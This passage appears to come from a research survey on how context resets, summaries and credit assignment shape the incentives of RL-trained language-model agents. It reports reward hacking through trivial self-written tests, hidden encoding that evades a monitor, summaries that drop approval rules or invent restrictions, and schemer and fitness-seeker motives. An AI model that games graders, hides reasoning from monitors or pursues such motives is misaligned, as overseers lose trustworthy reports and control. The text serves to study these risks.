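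Woolford and Suzuki reran the session many times from the moment just before compaction, using three compaction methods. Pi's default method has the model write a summary. The other two shorten the history by fixed rules and include a tool for looking up older material. One of them, pi-vcc, keeps a digest and the most recent stretch of work. The other, which Woolford and Suzuki designed, keeps everything the agent had said to the user, word for word and in order.

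| Method | Runs that kept the original plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Woolford and Suzuki's method | 24 of 35 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |

The decision appeared only in the agent's private reasoning, which Pi does not pass to the summariser. In 26 of the 35 default summaries, the summariser stated flatly that the plan was impossible, although the agent had already found a way to do it. Some agents then treated the false conclusion as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no official method existed.

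The agent's visible text often contained enough clues to recover the plan. When Woolford and Suzuki ran their method without access to the old reasoning, the agent still kept the plan in 40 of 70 runs. With a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, this version kept it in 14 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 for the default summary. Woolford and Suzuki preregistered their hypotheses, and the scorers did not know which method each run had used. But all the runs started from a single session, chosen because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the results do not show how often agents lose their plans.

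False entries in a summary can be as harmful as missing ones. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused it to fail. In 29 of them, the agent was following a specific entry in its summary. After compaction, the agent could not tell which entries came from the environment and which the summariser had inferred.

### When training preserves a restriction

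An outcome reward reinforces an agent for keeping a restriction in its notes only if dropping it lowers the expected reward. The agent may still keep it for other reasons, such as an instruction in the prompt or a habit from earlier training.

Suppose an agent has to rebuild a program without using the internet. It breaks this rule in 2 percent of episodes if its summary includes the rule and in 10 percent if the summary omits it. Its chance of passing the final tests is 50 percent if it obeys and 80 percent if it downloads the original code.

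| How the grader treats a violation | Expected reward if the summary keeps the rule | Expected reward if the summary drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.506 | 0.530 |
| Gives a reward of zero | 0.490 | 0.450 |

If the grader ignores violations, training slightly favors the summary that drops the rule, because summaries without the rule precede success a little more often. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat. If a violation earns zero, training favors keeping the rule, but the difference in expected reward is only 0.04. The difference between the good and bad notes in the earlier example was 0.5, so the training signal here is less than a tenth as strong. With noise from the rest of the episode, an agent could take a long time to learn to preserve a rule that it rarely breaks.

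Agents may be especially likely to learn to omit instructions to wait for approval from their summaries. If a training episode has no simulated user to give approval, an agent that waits may never finish, so the reward would favor leaving the instruction out. In deployment, the same omission could cause serious harm.

During training, SUPO copies the original prompt into every context, so summaries don't need to repeat the prompt's rules. An agent trained this way might learn to leave them out, and then lose them if it is run in a harness that keeps only the summary. It would still have a reason to record restrictions that came up later in the episode, provided that they affected the reward.

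Results from trained agents are consistent with this reasoning. In CAMG-RL's shop, a customer's requirements limit which later purchases succeed, so forgetting them lowers the reward. Success there rose from 11.6 to 97.1 percent with training, and erasing the notes did the most damage. CompactionRL's summaries also improved most in their accuracy about requirements, and the reward in those tasks depends on correct code. Neither study tests the reasoning directly by separating restrictions that the grader checks from those it doesn't check.

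OpenAI's experience suggests that grading can change what agents write in their summaries. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that the company found summaries from reinforcement learning in which the model had written instructions to itself. In one case, the model made up restrictions in one context and followed them in a later one. OpenAI flagged such text in 2.15 percent of summaries from one model and 0.27 percent from another. It credits better alignment grading with lowering the rate in later runs, though other changes between those runs could have contributed.

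Developers can also preserve side constraints without relying on the reward. Wang and colleagues used a small, separate model to read each user message and keep a list of these constraints, which the harness added to the context after every compaction. The list retained 90 to 95 percent of the constraints in their three main settings. In multiple-choice tests of what the agent would do next, the share of answers that followed the constraints rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent.

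## When effort in one context is repaid in a later one

An agent that writes a careful note uses tokens it could have used on the task, and the note helps only if a later context reads it. The note is an investment, meaning effort that uses resources in the current context and raises the final reward only through a later one. The term describes behavior, regardless of motive. Whether training favors investment depends mainly on which contexts get credit for the later success.

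### The price of a careful note

Suppose an agent near the end of its first context can write either a hasty summary or careful notes. With the hasty summary, its chance of completing the task is 0.5. Careful notes take effort away from the task, which lowers that chance by 0.05, but they raise it by 0.20 if a later context occurs.

If a later context is certain, careful notes raise the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.65. When all the contexts share one final reward, the first context gets credit for the full net gain of 0.15. If training instead scored each context only on its own progress, careful notes would be worth −0.05 to the first context, because their benefit would count toward the later context's score. If training updates only the last context, as in Traverse, the choice to write careful notes gets no direct update.

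As in the earlier example of a good and a bad note, we assume a single logit controls the choice. When both options are equally likely, the expected gradient is a quarter of the difference between their rewards.

| Training rule | Net value of careful notes to the first context | Expected gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| One final reward shared by all contexts | +0.15 | +0.0375 |
| Each context scored on its own progress | −0.05 | −0.0125 |
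| Only the last context trained | Not counted | 0 |

CompactionRL's smaller updates to early contexts would slow this learning but, with a reasonably accurate critic, would not reverse it.

Many tasks end before the context window fills up. If a later context occurs with probability q, the expected gain from careful notes under a shared reward is 0.20q − 0.05, which is positive when q exceeds 0.25. The notes gain an agent 0.05 on average if half its tasks need a second context, but lose it 0.03 if only a tenth do.

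Small gains are hard to learn from noisy results. If the agent tries both options equally often and succeeds about half the time, a difference of 0.15 in success rate reaches twice its standard error after roughly 180 episodes. A difference of 0.05 takes about 1,600.

The value of q can also change between training and use. An agent trained with a small window and deployed with a much larger one could learn to prepare for resets that rarely happen. The agent's behavior also affects q. Agents that learn to finish within one context, as SUPO's agents did when trained without its mask, have fewer chances to benefit from a summary.

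### What can carry an investment

Anything that survives a reset can carry an investment:

- Notes and summaries can save a later context from repeating a search or a failed repair.
- Tests take time to write but catch mistakes that a later context would otherwise miss.
- Helper scripts can, for example, rebuild a program and run it with the right settings.
- An orderly workspace has clear file names and no abandoned experiments that a later context could mistake for the solution.

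The same routes can carry things that developers don't want. Suppose the agent discovers in the first context that the grader checks only whether a certain file exists. It can then write a script that creates the file and a note on when to run it. If this incurs a penalty of 0.05 and adds 0.20 to the chance of a reward, training reinforces it as much as it would reinforce careful notes with the same penalty and benefit. The policy gradient depends only on the reward and the probabilities of the agent's tokens, so it reinforces a rigged test and a good test equally if they raise the score equally.

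*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports an unwanted investment of this kind by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Writing the tests earned a reward if they were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the code, taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The training reward was high, but the code did poorly on a separate set of good tests.

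In another of their experiments, the model reviewed simulated loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, while a monitor checked the model's working text for references to nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality in a form that the monitor missed, then use it in the final decision. Neither experiment included a context reset, but a summary could carry hidden information to a later context in the same way.

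Farquhar and colleagues propose training each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. They prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. In the example of careful notes, the overseer's estimate would replace the actual later benefit. If the overseer expects the notes to add 0.20, their net value is again +0.15, while a script the overseer considers useless stays at −0.05.

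This method therefore rewards investments that the overseer understands, but not good ones that the overseer fails to recognize. The overseer must also judge the step without seeing its results, since multi-step cheating can return if approval depends on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, because they consider the current risks too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

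### Notes that earn their reward from later questions

*Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an agent trained to do work in one context that helps in a later one. The agent reads a long text in chunks, with a new context for each chunk. It can add, change or delete titled entries in a memory bank, and it ends each context by rewriting a summary of one to three sentences. After the last chunk, questions about the text are answered in separate contexts, using the memory bank and a tool for searching the original. The agent is not given the questions while it takes notes.

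In training, the agent goes through each text 16 times, which produces 16 versions of the memory. Each version then serves the same set of questions. A context that writes notes receives the reward

R = 0.5 × V + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M

V is the share of the agent's memory commands that were valid, r₁ to r_M are the results on the M questions, and 0.5 is a fixed weight. If 90 percent of the commands were valid and the agent later answered six of ten questions correctly, the reward would be 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05. The first term rewards only proper tool use, so all the credit for useful content comes from later contexts.

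Every note-writing context in one pass through the text receives the same average result, so this is a form of equal credit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify which entry helped. But averaging over many questions answered from the same memory makes the signal less noisy. One of their training sets had about 34 questions per text, although another had only one. A single yes-or-no result with even odds has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of 34 independent results has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

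The training compares note-writing contexts with each other and compares answers only with other answers to the same question. When Zhang and colleagues put all the note-writing contexts and answers into one group, the average score across 13 tests of learning and recall fell from 75.9 to 70.0. Training the note-writing and the answering separately lowered it to 64.7.

To see what the notes contributed, they also removed the note-writing stage, which left the agent with only the search tool. All four versions in the table started from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

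| Agent | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 42.2 | 62.6 |
| Notes and search | 59.7 | 75.9 |

Notes added 17.5 points before training and 13.3 after it. Much of the improvement from training must therefore come from better searching and answering. No version kept the training on answers while withholding the later reward from the note-writing contexts, so the value of that reward was not tested directly.

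Stronger evidence comes from Ledger-QA, a test that Zhang and colleagues built from simulated conversations about personal expenses. One question might be how much was spent on meals over three months. That total appears nowhere in the text, so the agent does best if it keeps running records. Without reinforcement learning, the agent answered 30.5 percent of the questions correctly. After reinforcement learning on other ledgers of this kind, it answered 53.0 percent correctly, although its accuracy on plain addition barely changed (25.4 percent before and 25.1 percent after).

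The trained agent consulted its memory bank for every question and used nothing else for 92 percent of them. It was trained on ledgers with 10 conversations, but on ledgers with 500 it still answered 25 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 11.5 percent for the best of the other systems. In a sample of 57 errors on ledgers with 50 conversations, 37 arose when the agent wrote or updated its notes. In one case, it added 145.50 and 25.99 and recorded 166.49 instead of 171.49, which caused errors in later answers that relied on the entry.

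These results suggest that reward from later contexts can train an agent to write useful notes, but the agent gives up very little to write them. A note-writing context has no other task to neglect, and the reward doesn't penalize long notes. Because a later context is also certain to occur (q = 1 in the earlier example), almost any useful note is worth writing.

### Notes kept from one task to the next

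Agents face a more realistic choice when each context has its own task to complete. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of related tasks in the same environment. After each task, the model reads a record of what happened and rewrites a short set of hints, which the harness adds to the instructions for the next task. They call each task an episode, but here the whole sequence is one episode, and each task or hint rewrite is a segment.

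The return for a task is the average of its own reward and the rewards of all the tasks after it. For task j in a sequence of S tasks, it is

R_j = (r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_S) / (S − j + 1)

A context that rewrites the hints has no task reward of its own. Its return is the average of a small reward for following the required format and the rewards of the remaining tasks. Its advantage is that return minus the average return at the same position in eight parallel sequences.

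Suppose extra exploration in the first of four tasks lowers the reward there by 0.05 and raises it by 0.20 in each of the other three. The return for the first task then rises by (−0.05 + 0.60) / 4, or about 0.14. In the last task, the same exploration would only lower the reward by 0.05. The return for a task also leaves out the results of earlier tasks, which a later hint cannot have affected. In early experiments on the game described below, Chen and colleagues used the total reward of the sequence as a single outcome, and the agent did not learn effectively.

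The game, FrozenLake-Obscure, is designed so that information carried over from earlier tasks is valuable. The agent has to cross a small grid of ice without falling into a hole, using four buttons. The buttons' directions are shuffled for each new environment but stay the same for the whole sequence of tasks. An agent that starts with holes on three sides has a 75 percent chance of falling in on its first move, however well it reasons. A hint that lists each button's direction removes this risk from every later task.

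| Task in the sequence | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 45% |
| Fourth | 28% | 76% |

The model, Qwen3-8B, also improved on the first task, where it had no hints. But the gap between the first and fourth tasks grew from 10 to 31 points, which suggests that it also got better at collecting, recording or using information. The experiment does not separate these three skills. The prompt also includes a note that what the agent learns may help with later tasks, so training strengthened a behavior that was already in the instructions.

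One hint from the trained model correctly lists the four directions, then adds advice of little use, such as moving "in the direction that leads to the goal". This is consistent with how credit is assigned, since every token in a helpful hint gets the same advantage. A small length penalty was evidently not enough to remove the filler.

Effort in an early context can also be wasted if the agent uses the results badly in a later one. Chen and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to find low-cost routes across a grid where each square has a hidden cost. Before training, the model did better on the first task than on later ones, apparently because the partial map and its own hints confused it. After training, it did better on the later tasks. Across this environment and two others from science and engineering, the trained model roughly matched the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max running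 at a low reasoning setting.

The choice of training tasks matters too. If an agent can earn the full reward on every task without hints, training may improve only its performance on single tasks. Chen and colleagues also show, in a mathematical model with two possible actions, that if one action is correct too often during training, the agent can come to favor it whatever the context indicates. An agent trained in such an environment could learn to ignore its own notes.

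Some of the improvement carried over to other environments, but not always through the hints. After training only on FrozenLake-Obscure, Qwen3-8B became better at simulated command-line file tasks. But it did no better on later tasks in the sequence than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little in common. Higher scores in a new setting therefore don't show that an agent has learned to invest effort there for the sake of later tasks, unless early and late tasks are also compared.

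### An early loss repaid later

If training rewards effort that helps in a later context, agents might do worse at first in order to do better later. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, report results that fit this pattern. Their agents get up to three attempts at a task and stop once they succeed. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same position.

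An action in the first attempt is credited with

G = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃

where g₁ to g₃ are the rewards of the three attempts and γ is a discount, usually 0.6. Training credits each reflection with the reward of the next attempt. If careful notes cost 0.05 in one attempt and added 0.20 to the next, they would be worth 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.07. With γ below 0.25, they would no longer be worth writing.

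The table compares these agents with the strongest version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. Both started from Qwen3-4B.

| Environment | Training | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | Single attempts | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | Linked attempts | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Single attempts | 73.4% | 75.2% |
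| WebShop | Linked attempts | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | Linked attempts | 42.4% | 55.9% |

In MineSweeper, the agent trained on linked attempts scored 7.9 points lower than the single-attempt agent on the first attempt but 19.3 points higher by the third. The later gain outweighed the early loss under the discounting used in training. If a first-attempt success counts as 1 and that value is multiplied by 0.6 for each further attempt, the linked agent averages about 0.60 and the single-attempt agent about 0.54.

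The first-attempt loss appeared in MineSweeper and WebShop, where the agent starts with incomplete information, but not in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible. This pattern is consistent with the agents giving up early success to gather information. The linked agents also tried a wider variety of moves.

Less practice may be a simpler explanation for part of the linked agents' loss on first attempts. Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 24 attempts per task in each update. For the ordinary agents, all 24 were first attempts, while the linked agents had only eight first attempts and up to 16 later ones.

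These agents normally kept both the record of earlier attempts and their reflections in context. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the reflections, which is closer to a context reset, success within three attempts rose from 74.4 to 80.5 percent in MineSweeper. It also rose slightly in the other two environments, so the written reflections alone were enough for the agents to benefit from earlier attempts.

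The role of q is easiest to see in an experiment from *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025). An agent repeatedly chose among three slot machines with unknown payout probabilities. After each round, the machines were replaced with probability 1/n, so what the agent had learned about them remained useful for another round with probability 1 − 1/n. The scores in the table run from 0 for random choices to 1 for an agent that knows the best machine.

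| Average rounds before replacement (n) | Chance that the same machines remain | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The score rises partly because a longer run gives the agent more rounds to use the information, so it does not measure exploration alone. The agent also needed enough memory to succeed. It scored 0.55 with a context window of 64 tokens, but did no better than chance with 32.

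### Cooperating with a future self

Before language-model agents were common, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that sacrifice immediate reward to improve their future situation. They were concerned about systems that should not do this, such as a news recommender that can raise its accuracy either by predicting clicks better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

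They distinguish whether an incentive for a behavior is present, revealed, and pursued. An incentive is present if the behavior would improve performance. A present incentive is revealed to a learner that would learn the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden from a learner that would not. A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behavior is too hard to learn.

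In the example of careful notes, the incentive to write them is absent if every task ends within one context. If tasks continue across resets, the incentive is present because notes would raise overall success, but scoring each context on its own progress should keep it hidden. A shared final reward reveals it. The agent then pursues the incentive if it learns to write good notes during training.

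Krueger and colleagues adapted the prisoner's dilemma to test which learners respond to a hidden incentive. In the standard game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if both defect. In the adapted version, an agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
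|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the reward in the current round by 1/2 and raises the reward in the next by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating is therefore worth +1/2 if training credits an action with the rewards from both rounds, but −1/2 if it credits only the current round. Writing careful notes has the same structure, with smaller numbers.

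Krueger and colleagues set the discount on future rewards to zero, so a learner that worked as intended would defect. A basic policy-gradient method did so almost every time. Three other arrangements sometimes produced cooperation:

- Population-based training runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation was common with large populations and frequent replacement.
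- A second policy-gradient method, placed around the first, adjusted the learner to maximize its total reward over the last T rounds. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.
- Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, led to mostly cooperative behavior in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, and the agent otherwise always learned to defect.

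The second result is the simplest to explain. Each inner update did not account for the future, but the outer method measured performance over several rounds, so it credited cooperation with its later benefit.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every round. If one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the system replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. The system then replaces the original with the copy, and the cycle repeats. Defecting raises a learner's reward for one round and then lowers it, so defection does not take over the population.

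A Q-learning agent can cooperate because its value estimates mix the effect of an action with the effect of the circumstances in which it acts. An agent that mostly cooperates usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its cooperative actions tend to earn 0. During a stretch of defection, its defections mostly earn −1/2. Averaging these rewards can make cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting would always bring a higher immediate reward.

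Rentschler and Roberts found a more recent example of an agent that seemed to invest in later rounds without receiving credit from them. When they removed all credit from later rounds, the agent still explored the slot machines, with no appreciable loss of performance. They attribute this to behavior resembling Thompson sampling, which picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best, so uncertainty alone led the agent to try different machines. An agent that prepares for later contexts may therefore not have learned to do so from the rewards in those contexts. In a grid game that required several moves to reach a goal, however, removing the later credit lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

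### Removing the reason to invest

Krueger and colleagues also tested a way to hide the incentive again, which they call context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates still pays the cost, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. ("Context" here means the copy of the environment, not a context window.)

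In population-based training, swapping makes cooperation doubly disadvantageous because the benefit goes to a competitor. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic method, although cooperation still reached as much as 20 percent with 10 learners and replacement after every round. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

In a simulated news service, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster but also changed the users and their interests more. Swapping did not noticeably reduce those changes. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable there because the copies drift apart, so the best behavior in one may be wrong in another.

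A similar method for context resets could exchange notes within a group of eight attempts at the same task. Each second context would receive the notes from a different attempt, but training would still credit each first context with the result of its own attempt. Writing careful notes would then lower an attempt's expected reward by about 0.05 and bring that attempt no benefit. The notes would even count slightly against it, because a note that adds 0.20 to another attempt's chance of success raises the group's average reward by 0.025, and GRPO subtracts that average from the reward of the attempt that wrote the note.

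The exchange would probably have the same problem here as in the news service. After one context, eight coding agents may have changed different files, so notes from another attempt could describe code that does not exist. If only the notes were exchanged, the first context could also still influence later ones through tests, scripts and other files. Exchanging the whole workspace would prevent that, but the first context's reward would then be unrelated to anything it had done. If the method worked, it would remove the incentive to write useful notes as well as the incentive to rig tests.

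### Where the comparison with resets fails

In the prisoner's dilemma, the designers wanted the agent to ignore the future, so cooperation meant that their training had failed. Developers who share a final reward across context resets want the agent to invest in later contexts, so they deliberately credit early text with later success. A policy gradient then favors investment without an outer selection process or confounded averages. Because the training rule itself creates this incentive, for both useful and unwanted investments, the cooperation that Krueger and colleagues observed is not evidence that agents trained this way have a hidden tendency to invest.

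In the prisoner's dilemma, past cooperation raises the next reward automatically, even though the agent cannot observe it. A note, however, has no effect unless the agent reads it in a later context and acts on it. A rigged test or an altered grader is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because it can raise the score even if the agent doesn't know about it in later contexts.

The comparison is more useful for training meant to limit investment, for example by scoring each context on its own progress. The confusion that affected Q-learning should be a minor problem there. A policy gradient compares the actions an agent might take in the same context, so the advantage of inheriting good notes cancels out on average. Selection between versions of the agent is harder to exclude. Developers who train several versions and keep the one that completes the most tasks are selecting for success across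 all its contexts, even if each update was based on only one. This pressure is probably weak with only a handful of versions, since population-based training needed large populations and frequent replacement to produce much cooperation. It would grow if developers automated the search and compared many versions throughout training.

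## Motives that would produce the same trained behaviour

A final reward shared across contexts can train an agent to write careful notes, but the reward depends only on what the agent does. Two agents that write the same notes for different reasons can therefore earn the same reward, and training strengthens whatever computation produced the notes in each. Because their reasons differ, the two agents may behave differently in conditions unlike those in training.

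Here, an agent has a "motive" for X if it tends to choose actions that it expects to lead to X. The word implies nothing about feelings, and one agent can have several motives at once.

### Five reasons to write a good note

Suppose a coding agent has half fixed a bug when its context fills up, and it writes a good summary. This could be a learned habit, in which the request to summarise triggers a certain kind of text because similar text preceded success in training. An agent with only this habit would write a good summary whenever asked, even if no work remained and nobody would read it. It would not prepare for a reset in other ways, such as tidying its files in advance, and its summaries might get worse if a harness worded the request differently.

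The agent may instead want the task finished. It would write notes because the remaining work depends on them, and stop writing them once no work remained. It wouldn't matter whether the same model, another model or a person read the notes, as long as the reader could finish the task. Such an agent would also record user requirements that no test covers, because the task is incomplete without them.

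An agent that wants a high score would write the same notes as one that wants to finish the task, as long as finishing the task also earns a high score. Where the two goals differ, the score-seeking agent would have a strong reason to record tricks it believes fool the grader, and little reason to record requirements it believes the grader ignores. It would also tend to write down what the grader seemed to check, since that information would otherwise be lost when the context resets.

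An agent that wants to help whoever comes next would write notes to fit that reader's needs. It would warn about a broken tool even if the warning couldn't affect the task or the score, and it would write useful notes for a reader with a different job.

Finally, the agent may want its own activity or goals to continue. An agent that wants to keep working would rather be reset than finish the task, so it might leave work unfinished or find more to do. An agent that wants its goals to continue needs notes only for goals it picked up in the current context, because goals trained into the weights normally survive a reset. Its summaries would therefore argue for the newer goals as well as describe the state of the work.

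### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to predict which motives training favors. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that affect its actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence, and it tends to select patterns whose behavior causes them to be selected. A pattern's fitness is how strongly its actions lead to it having influence in deployment.

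Their causal graph describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers). The graph starts with the actions that a pattern favors, and arrows lead from these to passing the tests, some of which are erroneous, and to a good rating. Both raise the reward for the episode, which strengthens the patterns behind the actions and so gives them influence in deployment. That influence has further effects, such as long-term power for the AI. The reward number in the log files is on a side branch. It normally rises with the reward, but altering only the log would not change what training selects.

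To judge a motive, one finds its object on the graph and asks whether an agent pursuing that object would also gain influence in deployment. Three groups of motives do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want a close cause of it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that influence in deployment would bring about, such as long-term power, and perform well in training as a means to it.
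- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, each active in certain situations, that together produce high reward.

For an episode with two contexts and equal credit, the graph is longer. The first context's actions produce a note, which affects the second context's work. That work produces a result, which determines the reward. Because both contexts use the same weights, the reward strengthens the patterns that were active in either one.

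Four of the five motives are aimed at steps in this chain. The habit is aimed at the note itself, helpfulness at the second context's work, the wish to finish at the result, and the wish for a high score at the reward. Of these, only the wish for a high score makes the agent a fitness-seeker. The other three could be parts of a kludge. A wish for one's goals to continue into deployment is aimed at something that comes after selection, and it makes the agent a schemer. A wish only to keep working is off the main path, because a longer episode does not by itself earn more reward.

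The motives do not always earn the same reward. In the earlier example, if half the tasks need a second context, an agent that always writes careful notes gains 0.05 on average. An agent that can identify those tasks and writes careful notes only for them gains 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075.

That difference disappears if the harness requests a summary only right before a reset, because the habit then never produces an unnecessary summary. Training with this kind of compaction therefore does little to favour a more flexible motive over the habit. Training with memory files favours that motive more, because the agent has to decide when a note is worth writing.

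### What decides between equally fit motives

Mallen and Shlegeris call the remaining considerations implicit priors. One is how the model behaved before reinforcement learning. According to *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, when two ways of completing a task earn equal reward, training can amplify whichever one the model started with. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reward also acts only on motives the model tries out during training. Language models have probably been trained on many handoff notes, so a note-writing habit and ordinary helpfulness both seem likely to be stronger at the start of reinforcement learning than any wish for continued existence.

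Training in varied environments tends to favour general motives, because every environment can strengthen them, while a narrow motive is strengthened only where it applies. *Physics of RL* explores this by simulating many environments, where learning in one carries over to another depending on how similar they are. An agent that trains with summaries in one harness, memory files in another and hints in a third might do better with one general motive than with three separate habits. That motive could equally be a desire for a high score or a wish to see tasks finished.

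Many different long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme, that is, to perform well in training as a means to its goal. A motive chosen at random from those that produce good performance is therefore more likely to be one of these goals. However, a schemer also has to work out that performing well serves its goal. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that the part of this reasoning that training never uses could fade, leaving an agent that simply seeks reward.

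### Reward for the episode or for the action

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen further divides fitness-seekers into three kinds. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. A return-on-the-action seeker wants strong reinforcement of the action it is taking now. An influence-seeker would give up reward to keep its own pattern affecting the AI's behavior.

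Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not match a transcript. A context reset does not by itself end an episode. But if an agent reviews its own work and receives a separate reward for the review, the review is a new episode even though the transcript continues.

If an agent seeks reward for the episode, the actions in every later context that shares the reward serve the same goal. Mallen calls such actions "terminal allies". An agent that seeks reinforcement of a single action benefits from later contexts only if they raise the credit for that action.

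An action's return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. With one final reward and no discount, every action has the same return. The two kinds of agent therefore behave identically under equal credit, and training favors neither.

Unequal credit can separate the two motives. The table applies both to examples from earlier sections, using each action's advantage instead of its return because the advantage determines the update.

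| Training rule | Options in the first context | Choice of an agent seeking the final reward | Choice of an agent seeking reinforcement of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | Careful notes or a hasty summary | Careful notes | Careful notes |
| CompactionRL with an accurate critic | A quick plan or a thorough one | Thorough plan | Thorough plan |
| CompactionRL with a critic that predicts 0.4 instead of 0.7 | A quick plan or a thorough one | Thorough plan | Quick plan |
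| SuffiCE, with the agent working on the wrong file | A faithful summary or a corrective one | Corrective summary | Faithful summary |
| Traverse | Careful notes or a hasty summary | Careful notes | No preference |

With the inaccurate critic and with SuffiCE, the option that succeeds more often has the lower average advantage. The thorough plan has the lower advantage because more tokens follow it, and the corrective summary has the lower advantage because of the reward for continuity.

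Unequal credit does not always create a conflict. If training multiplied every advantage in the first context by 0.26, the best choice there would stay the same. Mallen makes a similar point about ordinary discounting, under which the agent has no reason at any step to constrain its later decisions.

Where the two motives conflict, Mallen expects training to favor the agent that seeks reinforcement of its actions, since reinforcement is what changes the weights. Mallen considers this less plausible if an action is a single token, which leaves the model little computation for working out what will be reinforced. Writing a whole summary gives it more, and an agent could also learn shortcuts that have the same effect. None of the experiments on context resets has looked for this kind of agent.

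If each context were scored only on its own progress, it would become a separate episode in Mallen's sense. An agent that sought reward for the episode would then no longer have a reason to write notes, but an agent that wanted the task finished still would.

### Objections to the model

The broadest objection is that the model leaves out reflection. In a comment on the original post, Oliver Habryka expected an AI's own thinking about its motives to be among the main influences on them as AIs become more capable. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that this was the most important omission and wrote that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of AI motives. Mallen also gave more weight to cultural processes, in which ideas spread between copies of an AI through memory and communication.

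That can happen through notes, when an agent writes down a conclusion about what it should care about and adopts it in a later context. Mallen and Shlegeris left open whether training would also shape the ideas that spread through a shared memory. Training can cover the tokens of summaries and notes within an episode, but in deployment the notes can keep changing while the weights stay fixed. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that shared context could turn initially modest motives into longer-term ones, so tests at the start of deployment may not describe an agent later on.

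Another commenter rejected the argument that scheming is likely because many possible goals would lead to it. They argued that the number of such goals is weak evidence unless one also knows how likely a neural network is to learn each of them. This seems right, and it applies to notes as well. Many goals would lead an agent to write good summaries, but a model that already has the habit of writing them needs no new goal to do so.

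The order of events in training can also matter. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an agent that is penalized early for a certain way of cheating and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. They accept that their model would help little if most motives formed this way. Context resets could produce such a history. SUPO agents trained without a mask learned to avoid summaries, and an agent that never reaches a second context cannot learn any motive from one.

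The model may also have limited predictive power. The paper proposing it acknowledges that its definition of a motive is broad enough to describe any behavior, because one can always say that an agent seeks the very actions it takes. The graph can be used to rule out motives that would have lost reward, but not to distinguish among those that would have earned the same reward. For notes under equal credit, the prediction therefore depends mostly on the implicit priors, which nobody has measured.

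In a clarification, Mallen defends the exercise by arguing that similar behavior in training can have very different results later. An agent that exploits a faulty test out of a narrow habit will probably do so only where the habit applies. But if the agent exploits the test because it wants reward, a more capable version may find new ways to get it.

### Evidence that training can produce reward-seeking

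Wanting a high score is the motive with the most direct experimental evidence. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which is earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. The program that steered a boat in circles in a racing game to collect points was reward-hacking without wanting a high score. An agent that does want one may decide against a trick because a grader would probably catch it.

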